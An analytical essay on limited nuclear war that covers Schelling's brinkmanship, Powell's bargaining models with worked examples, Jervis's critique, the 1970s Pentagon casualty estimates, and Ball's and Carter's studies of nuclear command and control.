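A government that would lose its own cities in a general nuclear war cannot convincingly threaten to start one on purpose. Robert Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead. Suppose Khrushchev has closed the road to Berlin and an American president sends a convoy down it. Neither man wants a nuclear war, but a nervous sentry might open fire, and the fighting might spread before either could stop it. Khrushchev has to decide whether to live with that risk or open the road. If he holds firm, the president faces the same decision about sending a larger convoy. A small nuclear strike used for brinkmanship works the same way but is far more dangerous. The value of its targets hardly matters, because the pressure comes from the risk that the war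 will escalate without anyone ordering it.

Schelling described the other method in a 1965 paper, *Controlled Response and Strategic Warfare*. He dismissed firing everything at once as "a futile act of heroic vengeance" that would use up all of a state's bargaining power (quoted in Matthew Costlow, *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?*, 2023). A state whose weapons could survive an attack would do better to fire a few and bargain with the rest. Klaus Knorr and Thornton Read had already edited a volume on the subject, *Limited Strategic War*, in 1962. Powell describes their approach, which relies on limited attacks against things the enemy's society values, as the second main answer to the credibility problem, and notes that it received much less attention than brinkmanship. His book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* explains why such attacks might not bring an all-out reply. An enemy who has lost four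 airfields still has cities to protect, so it has more reason to hold back than one who has lost everything.

Limited retaliation would work best if every missile crew were perfectly obedient and every radar perfectly accurate. Brinkmanship would hardly be possible under those conditions, because it depends on the risk that leaders will lose control of events. Each government in a limited exchange would have to count the explosions, work out what they were for, and make its own forces respond in kind or hold their fire. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this process "inherently frantic, noisy, and disruptive" and pointed out that the people conducting it would never have been through anything similar. He also thought that restraint in war required some collaboration between enemies. Late in the Second World War, Japan could no longer win but could still increase American losses. Both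 governments could therefore gain by negotiating, and Washington wanted a Japanese government able to order its scattered garrisons to surrender.

An actual strike would create both danger and damage, and the attacker could not control which of them its opponent noticed. As a result, the strike would have to look limited and still frighten the opponent into changing course, a problem that an article in Military Strategy Magazine describes with the writer Fred Kaplan's phrase "unresolvable dilemma." The dilemma is real for brinkmanship, since anything that reassures the opponent also reduces the pressure. It is less serious for limited retaliation, because a Soviet leader could be quite sure that the next American strike would also be limited and still badly want to avoid it.

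Readers disagree about which method Schelling recommended. A contributor to *Book Review Roundtable* compares Schelling's memo to Kennedy about Berlin to a Rorschach test, because some readers see an argument for signalling in it and others see one for limited and flexible nuclear options.

### Resolve and costly signals

Powell defines a state's resolve in a brinkmanship crisis as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that giving up West Berlin would cost the United States 40 units, a nuclear war would cost it 1,000, and keeping the city would cost nothing. If holding on carries a 1 per cent risk of war, the expected cost is 10, so the United States should hold on. At 4 per cent the expected cost reaches 40, and beyond that it should give way. American resolve is therefore 4 per cent. The general formula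 is:

Resolve = (value of winning − value of yielding) ÷ (value of winning − value of war)

A state's resolve rises when it cares more about the dispute and falls when war would be more destructive, so two states with equally destructive arsenals can differ in resolve. The Soviet Union, for example, could have as many missiles as the United States and still care less about Berlin.

If Soviet resolve were 2 per cent and both governments knew these figures, there would be no crisis. Moscow would know it would eventually have to back down, so it would do better to leave the road open. In Powell's analysis, brinkmanship crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks the other may give way.

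Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, objected that this picture of a crisis as a contest in taking risks lacks empirical support. They argued that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War, and that theorists had never specified how events would get out of control. Powell had already answered the point about caution. In his account, states raise the risk reluctantly, because backing down looks even worse. He cited the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that senior officials during the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of that, and used the risk to influence Soviet choices. Powell's answer is more convincing than the objection, although it does not show how large the risk was.

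A government cannot remove doubt about its resolve by announcing that it is resolute, because a bluffing government would make the same announcement. People expect a country to defend its own territory. Schelling observed that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first calculated whether to do so. People are less sure that a country will defend somebody else's city, so its government has to send a costly signal, an act that reveals resolve because an irresolute government would be less likely to take it. A limited nuclear strike could be such a signal because it invites retaliation and makes general war more likely, but it reveals resolve only if an irresolute government would be less willing to make it.

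### Powell's model of limited retaliation

Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, applied the same kind of analysis to damage inflicted in instalments. His model is a sequential bargaining game with incomplete information. In outline, two states in a dispute take turns choosing whether to give way or inflict limited damage. Each knows how much punishment it would bear to win but has to guess how much the other would bear. If Moscow loses an airfield and strikes back, Washington should think it more likely that Moscow is resolute, but it cannot be certain, because an irresolute Soviet leader might strike back once in the hope that Washington was even less resolute.

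Powell then looked for the game's equilibria, in which neither state could do better by changing its own strategy and each state's beliefs fit the way the other behaves. In many games of this kind, irresolute states bluff some of the time, so each small strike is evidence of resolve but not proof. If they never bluffed, one strike would prove resolve, and every irresolute state would then want to make one. Bluffing would be pointless if they always did it, because a strike would then prove nothing.

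Powell found that states prefer relatively small, less destructive options. A state that expects its opponent to answer in kind suffers less damage if it launches a small strike than a large one, and both sides keep more to bargain over. In 1974 Kissinger worried that too mild a strike would lead the enemy to respond tit for tat. In a bargaining game, such a reply is an ordinary move and need not mean that the strategy has failed.

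He also found that states would want counterforce options, which are attacks on the enemy's military forces, even if these could not reduce the total damage the enemy could do. This is surprising because the usual reason to destroy a missile is to stop the enemy from firing it. States would probably want these options because a strike on an isolated base kills fewer people than a strike on a city, so a state that can attack bases can inflict a smaller instalment of damage. In practice, strikes on missiles also give the enemy a reason to fire its remaining missiles before losing them, as the Joint Chiefs had warned in 1969.

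The most awkward finding for Schlesinger was that smaller options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Suppose a state would gain 20 by winning a dispute. It thinks its opponent is equally likely to yield to a strike or to retaliate with a strike of the same size, and it would drop the dispute if the opponent retaliated. If each strike does 50 units of damage, the state has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 25, so it does not attack. If each strike does only 10 units of damage, the expected loss falls to 5, and it does attack. The smaller weapon therefore creates an even chance of a nuclear exchange in a dispute that would otherwise have had none, even though neither side has miscalculated or become overconfident.

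Powell reached a similar result in his 2003 analysis of missile defences. He concluded that unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because a somewhat safer United States would press its interests harder. Small options reduce the expected harm of a confrontation in much the same way.

A model of deliberate damage cannot estimate how many of these small exchanges would grow into general wars, so it does not settle whether small options increase the overall danger. But Powell's result shows that Schlesinger's critics did not need to assume that leaders were reckless. Sensible leaders might use small weapons more readily for the same reason they would prefer to own them.

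Kilgour and Zagare's rival model is more encouraging. In their game, a challenger decides whether to start a conflict, and the defender can concede, reply at the same level or escalate. After a reply at the same level, the challenger can stop there or escalate, and if it escalates, the defender can too. The challenger usually starts a conflict only when it expects the defender to concede. Sometimes it misjudges the defender, meets a limited reply and stops there because it expects any escalation to bring a larger response. Kilgour and Zagare point to the Cuban missile crisis and the Korean War as examples. They also find that adding a lower level of conflict can make the status quo more stable, which helps Schlesinger's case. But they assume that both sides know whether anyone has crossed the line between limited and all-out conflict. General Meyer doubted this when he said that the Soviets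 would not see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited.

Powell also found that uncertainty may significantly strengthen deterrence. If Moscow knew that Washington would give up after losing one base, it could get its way by threatening one base. Even an irresolute American government is protected if Moscow thinks it might continue through the loss of ten. So uncertainty makes crises possible but also discourages some states from starting them. This suggests a limit to William Colby's advice that Washington should tell the Soviets about its concept of limited nuclear strikes. Washington could usefully explain how to recognise a limited strike, but it would lose some protection if it disclosed how many strikes it was prepared to make or endure.

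### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, one state, the coercer, wants another, the target, to stop doing something. The target would lose 40 by yielding. The coercer could inflict a further loss of 60 with the force it has withheld, but would use that force only if it were resolute. The target initially thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the coercer is resolute, so its expected loss from the withheld force is 0.3 × 60 = 18. This is less than the 40 it would lose by yielding, so it carries on.

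A resolute coercer strikes in every round. An irresolute one strikes with probability 0.25 in each round, hoping to pass for resolute. After the first strike, the target revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.632

The expected threatened loss rises to 37.9, which is still just below the cost of yielding. An irresolute coercer would strike twice with a probability of only 0.25 × 0.25, so after a second strike the calculation becomes:

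0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0625) = 0.873

The expected threatened loss is now 52.4, and the target yields. If each strike also carries an independent 5 per cent chance of general war, the whole sequence is as follows.

| Strikes so far | Chance that the coercer is resolute | Expected threatened loss | Cumulative chance of general war | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18 | 0% | Carry on |
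| 1 | 63.2% | 37.9 | 5% | Carry on |
| 2 | 87.3% | 52.4 | 9.75% | Yield |

The damage that the two strikes have already done does not affect the target's decision, because yielding would not undo it. Schelling made the same point when he wrote that the pain itself matters less than its influence on somebody's behaviour. He also wrote that coercion requires a possible bargain, in which the victim loses less by complying than by refusing. Here the target would lose 40 by yielding and risks losing 60 by refusing, so a bargain exists. If yielding meant losing 70, no number of strikes would persuade the target to yield.

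The bargain also depends on the target believing that yielding will end the threat. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a resolute coercer will use the withheld force even if it yields. After two strikes, its expected loss from yielding would be 40 + 26.2 = 66.2, while it would still expect to lose 52.4 by holding out. The target would then have a reason to resist even though the strikes had proved the coercer's resolve.

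A strike is a weaker signal of resolve when an irresolute state would be more willing to make it. Suppose the coercer switches to a much smaller strike, which an irresolute state would make with probability 0.6. The expected threatened loss is then only 32.6 after two strikes and 39.9 after three, just short of the loss from yielding, so the coercer needs a fourth. If each strike still carried a 5 per cent chance of general war, four would carry an 18.5 per cent chance. For four smaller strikes to be no more dangerous overall than two of the original ones, each could carry a chance of at most about 2.5 per cent. A planner considering a smaller strike therefore has to weigh how much less dangerous it is against how much more willing an irresolute state would be to make it.

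A coercer has to care a great deal about a dispute to risk even limited strikes, although they may be more credible than massive ones. In Powell's terms, a coercer that expects to need two strikes must have a resolve of at least 9.75 per cent, which means that general war can cost it no more than about ten times as much as losing the dispute. In the Berlin example, war cost the United States 25 times as much as losing the city, so American resolve was 4 per cent and even a single strike would have been too risky.

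The example simplifies Powell's game by fixing how often an irresolute coercer bluffs and by not letting the target strike back. In his game, both sides have to work out how often to bluff, and both can inflict damage.

### Military power and the risk it brings

A strike too small to affect the battle may still show resolve, but many states would want a strike to do both. Powell took up this problem in a later model. He noted that the balance of military strength plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because theorists' assumptions exclude it. In some actual crises, leaders had faced a trade-off because using more military power improved their chances on the battlefield but also raised the risk of a catastrophe.

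Suppose a challenger would gain 100 by winning and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A small force would win half the time and carry a 1 per cent risk of war. A large force would win 80 per cent of the time but carry a 6 per cent risk. Allowing for the chance of war, the small force is worth about 40 and the large one about 15, so the challenger uses the small force. If the large force carried only a 2 per cent risk, it would be worth about 58, and the challenger would use it instead.

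Powell found that when using more military power raises risk more steeply, very violent conflicts become rarer but less violent ones become more common. This fits the invented figures, in which the danger of using a large force leads the challenger to fight with a small one. It also helps explain the disagreement between Kissinger, who wanted a decisive military effect, and Schlesinger, who wanted fewer casualties. They were choosing different points on the same trade-off between power and risk, without a reliable estimate of how much risk more force would add.

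His main result was that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. If the defender will probably stand firm, the challenger will probably have to bear whatever danger it creates, so it creates less. If an attacker uses a small strike as a signal, its opponent may therefore conclude that the attacker kept the strike small because it expected to lose a contest of resolve.

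*Threading the Needle* (2025) applies similar reasoning to conventional war between nuclear powers. To coerce a nuclear rival with a limited conventional victory, a state has to restrain its own forces, which makes it harder to win. The rival can make this harder still by adopting a nuclear posture that makes any conventional attack more likely to escalate. Opportunities for this kind of coercion should therefore be rare. The argument is stronger for limited nuclear strikes, because they have already crossed the most obvious threshold, the one between conventional and nuclear weapons.

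Larger arsenals may not help much either. *Threading the Needle* gives nuclear superiority only a limited role in crisis bargaining. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* goes further and finds serious flaws in the logic and evidence behind the view that superiority makes rivals back down.

### Jervis's critique

The political scientist Robert Jervis attacked American nuclear planning in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He thought planners were applying ideas from before nuclear weapons, when a state could win by destroying the other side's forces. He argued that counterforce made no sense once both superpowers could destroy each other whatever happened on the battlefield, and that the outcome of a crisis would depend on resolve and the risk of escalation. The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Revolution Matters in an Era of Emerging Great Power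 Competition* (2024) quotes another passage, in which Jervis said that having more nuclear options than an adversary would not help much in ending a war and so should not bring much advantage in peacetime.

Jervis thought small strikes could have some use for coercion, although the publisher's summary of the book refers to "almost inevitable escalation". In a passage quoted by Costlow, he wrote that a state unwilling to fight an all-out war could rationally take steps with, say, a 10 per cent chance of causing one, which is almost exactly the risk of two strikes in the worked example. He expected the danger of all-out war, rather than carefully chosen damage, to persuade an opponent, and a state can create that danger without an elaborate set of target options.

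This view leads to the objection that an opponent may mistake restraint for weakness. The worked example assumed that a resolute coercer always makes the small strike. Suppose instead the target thinks that a resolute coercer would usually make a large strike and would choose a small one only a quarter of the time, while an irresolute coercer would make a small strike half the time and otherwise do nothing. After one small strike, the target lowers its estimate of the chance that the coercer is resolute from 0.3 to about 0.18, and the expected threatened loss falls from 18 to 10.6, so using a nuclear weapon has made the coercer's threat less believable.

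The arithmetic is the same as before, and only the target's belief about how resolute states behave has changed. The attacker could try to correct the target's impression by visibly preparing the forces it held back, but this would look much like preparing for a general attack.

The opponent can also signal its resolve with a matching strike. If the United States destroys four Soviet airfields, the Soviet Union can destroy four American ones. American leaders would then have to revise their beliefs about Moscow, and the contest would continue with greater damage and risk. An opponent can also resist without matching the strike. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps too small to trigger the threatened response. A Soviet army that had halted after an American strike might start forward again one village at a time, and Washington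 would have to decide at each village whether to use another nuclear weapon.

Jervis did think that a state defending the status quo might accept a level of risk that an aggressor would find intolerable. If the Soviet Union invaded Iran, the United States would be defending the status quo and might have the advantage. But once American weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, Soviet leaders would probably see themselves as the defenders. A strike inside an opponent's homeland may therefore strengthen the opponent's resolve.

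### The replies of Kahn and Schelling

In *On Escalation* (1965), quoted by Costlow, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn predicted that the first use of nuclear weapons would make both sides so afraid of escalation that they would probably agree to a ceasefire almost immediately. Kissinger had been making a similar prediction since 1957.

Kahn's argument is a good reply to the view that leaders would escalate out of pride or habit, but a weaker reply to William Colby's worry about misunderstanding. A Soviet leader who believed that the first four weapons were meant to blind his radars before the main attack would have a reason to launch his own missiles at once.

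In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), recorded for a television history of the nuclear age, the interviewer asked Schelling whether any nuclear war must grow into a huge intercontinental one. He replied, "Certainly not inevitably." He argued that a state expecting a large war would not begin with a small strike, because that would be "wasting the opportunity to start the big war on your own terms" and would give the enemy a chance to reply as it chose. A small strike should therefore show both sides that the attacker neither expected nor intended a much bigger war.

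An attacker who wanted to disarm the Soviet Union would lose most of the advantage of surprise by first destroying four airfields. This is the best reply to the fear that a limited strike would look like the start of a general attack. Schelling's reasoning also fits limited retaliation well, because the target can believe that the other side does not want general war and still expect another limited strike.

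The reply is weaker as a defence of brinkmanship. The more the target believes that the attacker wants to keep the war small, the less reason it has to fear deliberate escalation, leaving only the chance of an accident to frighten it. The target also has to recognise that the strike is small before its own forces act. According to GBH's summary of the interview, Schelling thought there was no reliable way to control the use of nuclear weapons, only the hope of preventing a use that everyone would instantly regret.

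Costlow cites Kahn, Kissinger, Schelling and Jervis, along with the strategists Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter, to show that thinkers with very different views agreed that a small nuclear war need not become a general one. They did agree, but on a modest claim. In the worked example, two strikes leave a better than 90 per cent chance of avoiding general war and could still be a terrible gamble. The theorists disagreed about how likely escalation was, and none had data on a nuclear exchange.

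Costlow adds that, even with reliable command systems, a nuclear war can stay limited only if both sides believe it can, prefer that to an unlimited war, and sense that the opponent may think the same. Edward Warner's *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (1989) found, much as the 1973 working group had, that the Soviets had some interest in limiting nuclear use but strongly preferred to strike first. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials told interviewers that their public insistence on a massive response had been meant to strengthen deterrence. They generally did not know how their leaders would have reacted to a limited American strike, except that the leaders would have met to discuss the options.

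## What damage estimates and studies of command systems found

Kahn and Schelling expected leaders to recognise a small strike and to see good reasons to stop. Whether they would depends partly on how many people the strike would kill and whether radars, radios and command posts would still work afterwards, which bargaining theory leaves aside. American and Australian researchers studied both questions between 1974 and 1985. Their results counted against Kahn and Schelling's expectation for the large attacks that planners called limited, but were much less conclusive about very small ones.

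### The Pentagon's 800,000 deaths

In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out attack. Senator Clifford Case asked how the Pentagon had worked this out, and in September Schlesinger returned with computer calculations for a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American intercontinental missiles, with a one-megaton warhead exploding in the air above each underground silo. The physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) report in *Limited Nuclear War* that the Pentagon expected about 800,000 civilian deaths, provided people had good shelters and used them.

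Schlesinger wanted only a handful of weapons for his smallest options, far fewer than the more than a thousand warheads in this attack. But the estimate of fewer than a million deaths helped his case, because a handful of weapons would presumably kill very few people.

The senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, to check the figures. Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired its panel, according to a Senate letter printed in the office's later, broader study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Sidney Drell was a member. In February 1975 the panel reported that the Pentagon's casualty figures were "substantially too low", partly because the analysts had neglected the slower effects of the explosions.

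The panel also objected that the hypothetical attack was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles. Drell wrote in an article reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), a congressional hearing record, that the attack would destroy well under half of those missiles even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly. The Pentagon had in effect counted the deaths from an attack that Soviet planners had little reason to order. The panel therefore asked for estimates of military damage to go with the estimates of deaths, and the Pentagon supplied them in July 1975.

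| Soviet attack | Civilian deaths | Military damage |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton airburst per silo (the 1974 estimate) | 0.8 million | Well under half of the silos, by Drell's calculation |
| Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, one in the air and one at the surface | 5.6 million | 42% of the silos |
| Two 3-megaton warheads per silo, one in the air and one at the surface | 18.3 million | 80% of the silos |
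| Two 1-megaton surface bursts per silo, plus attacks on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% of the missiles, 60% of the bombers caught on the ground, 90% of the submarines in port |

Even these figures may overstate what the attacker would achieve, because the first warheads to reach a missile field would destroy or deflect some of those behind them, an effect called fratricide. In *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, a largely historical study, Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 models of Soviet-American exchanges. He points out that the constraints weakening an American attack would weaken a Soviet one in the same way.

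After the heaviest attack on the silos, the United States would still have more than 200 of its land-based missiles, along with its bombers and the submarines at sea. Drell and von Hippel concluded that a strike with few casualties would be militarily insignificant, and that a strike that seriously damaged American strategic forces would kill millions.

Their conclusion is convincing for attacks meant to disarm an opponent, but a coercive strike need not disarm anyone. Drell and von Hippel asked why a small response could not target an air base, a naval base or a storage depot, and noted that American weapons could already destroy such places. They mainly objected to Schlesinger's request for missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. The Soviet Union kept about three quarters of its deterrent force in land-based missiles, so its leaders might respond to such weapons by planning to strike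 first in a crisis, or to launch as soon as their radars detected an attack.

### How one assumption changes the total

The July calculations changed several assumptions at once, but the Pentagon also tested some separately. Changing the height of the explosions had the largest effect. A warhead that explodes at the surface melts or vaporises thousands of tons of soil and mixes it with radioactive material. The heavier particles fall within a day or so, over an area stretching hundreds of miles downwind. Other things being equal, surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as airbursts. The Pentagon rated the two about equally effective against silos, but surface bursts required less accuracy, so an attacker with inaccurate missiles had a reason to choose them despite the extra fallout.

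The wind mattered nearly as much. One hypothetical attack would have caused three times as many casualties with typical March winds as with typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel calculated the fallout from two one-megaton surface bursts on each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With winds averaging 20 miles an hour, the zone in which people indoors would probably die reached the Illinois-Indiana border, and at 60 miles an hour it reached Virginia. An attacker trying to show restraint can choose the warhead and the height of the explosion, but the weather partly determines how restrained the attack looks a month later.

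The third big assumption concerns shelter, and an example from Drell and von Hippel shows why it matters. Fallout arrives ten hours after an explosion and gives people outdoors 250 rems an hour. A rem is a unit of the biological effect of radiation, and a dose of 450 rems over a few days kills about half of those who receive it. The radiation weakens about sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in the time since the explosion.

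The ground floor of an ordinary house lets in a third of the radiation, so people inside would receive 450 rems in less than eight hours. A shelter that lets in a fiftieth would limit their dose to about 145 rems over the first 30 days, below the level at which radiation sickness usually begins. The same fallout could therefore kill most people who stayed in ordinary houses while their neighbors in shelters survived.

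The Pentagon assumed that about 60 per cent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. When its analysts halved the assumed protection, estimated deaths rose by more than half. Drell and von Hippel thought it highly unlikely that people could stay that well sheltered for a month without a much larger civil defence programme. The physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner, whose article the Joint Committee also reprinted, were more hopeful and believed that evacuation and simple shelters could save a large part of the population at modest cost. But they too warned that an evacuation during a crisis would "greatly aggravate the situation". A government that evacuated its cities to keep a war limited would appear to be preparing for a general one.

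Three versions of the attack on missiles, bombers and submarines, which the Joint Committee listed together, show the combined effect of these assumptions most clearly. Each destroyed roughly 60 per cent of its military targets, but estimated deaths were 3.2 million, 6.7 million or 16.3 million, depending mainly on how high the warheads exploded and how well people sheltered.

### Five air bases

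The Pentagon's list also includes a case much closer to a limited nuclear option, in which the Soviet Union is losing a war in Europe and attacks the five American bases from which heavy transport aircraft are supplying NATO. One 200-kiloton warhead on each base would kill 70,000 people. Using 1.2-megaton warheads instead would kill 210,000, or 135,000 if the attacker aimed to one side of the bases to spare the people living nearby.

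These results support Schlesinger's instruction to reduce casualties with smaller warheads and careful aiming, but they also show the limits of that approach. Even the lowest figure is higher than the number of American servicemen who died in the Vietnam War, and the deaths would come in one day on American soil. A president might recognise five explosions at five airlift bases as a limited attack, but he would have to explain to the public why he was treating it as one.

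Targets far from cities can be hard to find. Silos are in thinly populated country, but destroying them may require surface bursts, which cause fallout. Many bomber and submarine bases are near towns. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the immediate effects alone would put nearly 200,000 people at risk in an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State, and more than 200,000 in an attack on the submarine facility near Charleston. It also studied a ten-missile attack on oil refineries, a target like the one the Strategic Air Command had proposed to Schlesinger in 1974. It found that economic recovery would be possible, but that the impact of even a "small" attack would be enormous.

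The damage would also take time to appear. In the first hour, leaders would know little beyond the number and location of the explosions. Fallout might take eight hours to settle, and the bleeding that often precedes death from radiation begins two or three weeks after exposure. An attack that looked restrained on the first day could look like mass killing by the end of the month, while the two governments were still bargaining. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* concludes that the victims of a large strike on nuclear forces would find it hard to tell it from a deliberate attack on the population.

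For years, outsiders had few ways to check such estimates. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel wrote in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986) that their group was the first outside government with the tools to calculate the consequences of whole attacks. Until then, the public debate had relied largely on the Pentagon's 1975 figures, which left out later cancers and the breakdown of medical care, food supply and transport.

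### Ball's argument about control

In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball published a paper on whether leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. Ayson (2015), in *Controlling nuclear war*, calls it very widely cited. *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (LIN, 1983), a condensed version posted to an online arms discussion list, sets out the steps of the argument.

Ball began by comparing what the two strategies require of a command system. If a government plans to answer any attack with its whole arsenal, the system has to survive only long enough to send one order. A government that plans a controlled response has to find out what the enemy hit, choose a reply, send precise orders, learn what happened and talk to the enemy, and it may have to repeat all of this. Extra radios and command posts are backups under the first strategy, but under the second each has its own job,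 and losing one may make a particular option impossible.

He then went through the American system part by part, and found every part fragile.

| Part of the system | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Fixed command centres | An accurate missile could destroy them, however well protected |
| Airborne command posts | Crew fatigue, lack of engine oil and the loss of airfields would limit their use to about three days |
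| Satellites | An enemy could blind their sensors or attack their few, unprotected ground stations |
| Radars and radio stations | Their antennas are large, fixed and easy to destroy |
| High-frequency radio | Nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere and can black out the signal |
| The hot line to Moscow | Its American terminals were in the fixed command centres, including Washington |

The three-day limit comes from a 1981 Christian Science Monitor report on the paper, *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*. Almost all the equipment was also vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can burn out electronics over a very wide area. Nobody had been able to test the effect at full scale since the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere.

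Ball's analysis shows why even an attacker who tries to spare the enemy's command system, as Schlesinger's guidance required, would find it difficult. Explosions aimed at other targets can still black out radio links and damage unprotected electronics, just when commanders are flooding the remaining channels with messages. An attacker also has a strong temptation to strike the command system deliberately. By Ball's estimate, 2 per cent of the Soviet Union's warheads could have left the American system unable to manage a measured response, and Soviet doctrine had always emphasised attacks on command.

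Leaders who expected to lose their communications would have a reason to use their weapons while they could still send orders. A limited strike is supposed to give the enemy time to think, but these leaders would feel that time was running out. Ball concluded that a president would in practice have to choose between large-scale retaliation and no nuclear response, and that the West should rely more on conventional forces.

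*The man who sank the myth of controlled nuclear warfare* (Kampmark, 2016) quotes Ball's view that control of a nuclear war was not tenable "beyond the detonation of several tens of nuclear weapons". The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which published Ball's paper, had given a similar figure a year earlier. According to a July 1980 newspaper report, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, the institute thought leaders were unlikely to have enough information for full control once an exchange passed 50 to 100 detonations.

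A strike on four airfields would fall below these thresholds, and Ball accepted that a few careful attacks meant to show resolve could have a "salutary effect". His evidence therefore counts mainly against long exchanges and Schlesinger's larger options, and his conclusion that a president could choose only between everything and nothing goes further than this evidence. But the margin below the thresholds is small. If four warheads bring a reply of eight, and each later strike doubles the one before, the total reaches 60 after two strikes by each side. Location also matters, since four warheads on airfields would do much less harm to communications than one in space.

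### Carter's chain of events

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence, identified three assumptions behind the idea of a single proportionate reply. They are that the president knows how much damage the enemy has done, that the counterattack resembles what the president had in mind, and that the enemy's leaders recognise it as appropriate.

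The first assumption depends on sensors. Satellites would detect the hot exhaust of the missiles, and radars would then track the warheads. The United States was also planning to equip its navigation satellites with detectors that could locate each explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre. These would register the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, whose pattern depends on the power of the warhead. Carter thought this record of the explosions might be the only clear sign a president would get of the scale and intent of an attack.

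However, a state sending a signal depends on the other side's sensors, which the United States could not supply during a war.

Sensors can also report attacks that are not happening. In 1980 a faulty component at the North American air defence headquarters produced warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The staff recognised the warnings as false because the number of missiles reported changed erratically and the international situation was calm. Carter worried that a less obvious fault could occur when tensions were higher.

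He illustrated the problem with a chain of eight steps. Soviet forces carry out a limited attack as ordered, American sensors describe it correctly, American leaders understand its purpose, and their orders for a reply get through. American forces then carry out the reply, Soviet sensors describe it, Soviet leaders understand it, and their order to stop gets through. Carter arbitrarily gave each step a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance that all eight go right is:

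0.9⁸ = 0.43

The exchange therefore ends as intended less than half of the time, although each step is quite reliable. This result depends heavily on the invented failure rate. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the exchange ends as intended 66 per cent of the time, and with a 1 per cent chance, 92 per cent. Failure would not necessarily lead to general war, because a president who receives a garbled report might wait. Carter's example also treats the steps as independent, while in a real war one damaged radar or one wrong belief about the enemy could cause several of them to fail.

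Carter was less pessimistic than Ball about the equipment. He pointed out that a president would be most likely to want a limited reply after a limited attack, when much of the command system would still be working. He also described practical improvements, such as satellites that could operate without ground stations, mobile control centres in trucks, and radio links at higher frequencies that resist jamming and blackout. The two governments could agree in advance on a radio channel for use if the hot line failed. The Reagan administration was already spending on command improvements under an $18 billion programme announced in 1981. Ball replied that the Soviet Union could cancel out such improvements at relatively little expense by adding a few more warheads, which cost less than protecting a whole network.

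### What has improved and what has worsened

Modern weapons weaken part of the casualty argument. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains that missiles have become accurate enough to destroy protected targets with airbursts, which cause little local fallout. The inaccuracy that made surface bursts attractive in 1975 is largely gone, and so is most of the fratricide problem. Greater accuracy also lets a smaller warhead destroy the same target. A strike on a remote military target could now kill far fewer people than the Pentagon's calculations suggested, although a strike on an air base beside a town would still endanger the people living there.

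The same accuracy has made command systems easier to attack. Press estimated that even the United States, with its large and dispersed network, probably had only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with about 500 targets for an enemy trying to destroy its missiles, bombers and submarines. Even an attack that only slowed warnings or orders might make the victim suspect that the attacker was buying time for a disarming strike.

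Ball's limit of several tens of explosions assumes that the command system is intact when the first one goes off, but conventional war could damage it before then. Press observed that almost every major American campaign since 1991 has opened with heavy attacks on the enemy's radars, communications and leaders. Many nuclear states run their conventional and nuclear forces through some of the same command systems, so these attacks could unintentionally damage nuclear command. By the time one side used a nuclear weapon as a signal, the other might already have lost the radars it needed to see that the strike was small.

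Press thought the problem was most serious for Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, all of which rely on nuclear weapons to offset their opponents' stronger conventional forces. To use those weapons as they say they would, they must follow the battle through days or weeks of bombing, know which of their own weapons survive, plan and order a limited strike, judge its effect, and still be able to negotiate. The states with the most ambitious plans for limited use may therefore be among the least able to carry them out.

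More governments are also involved now. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with nuclear command systems, and found no common standards for how well those systems should perform. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* adds that hacking an opponent's nuclear command can confuse the opponent's decisions and give both sides reasons to misrepresent their strength.

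### The same figures, opposite conclusions

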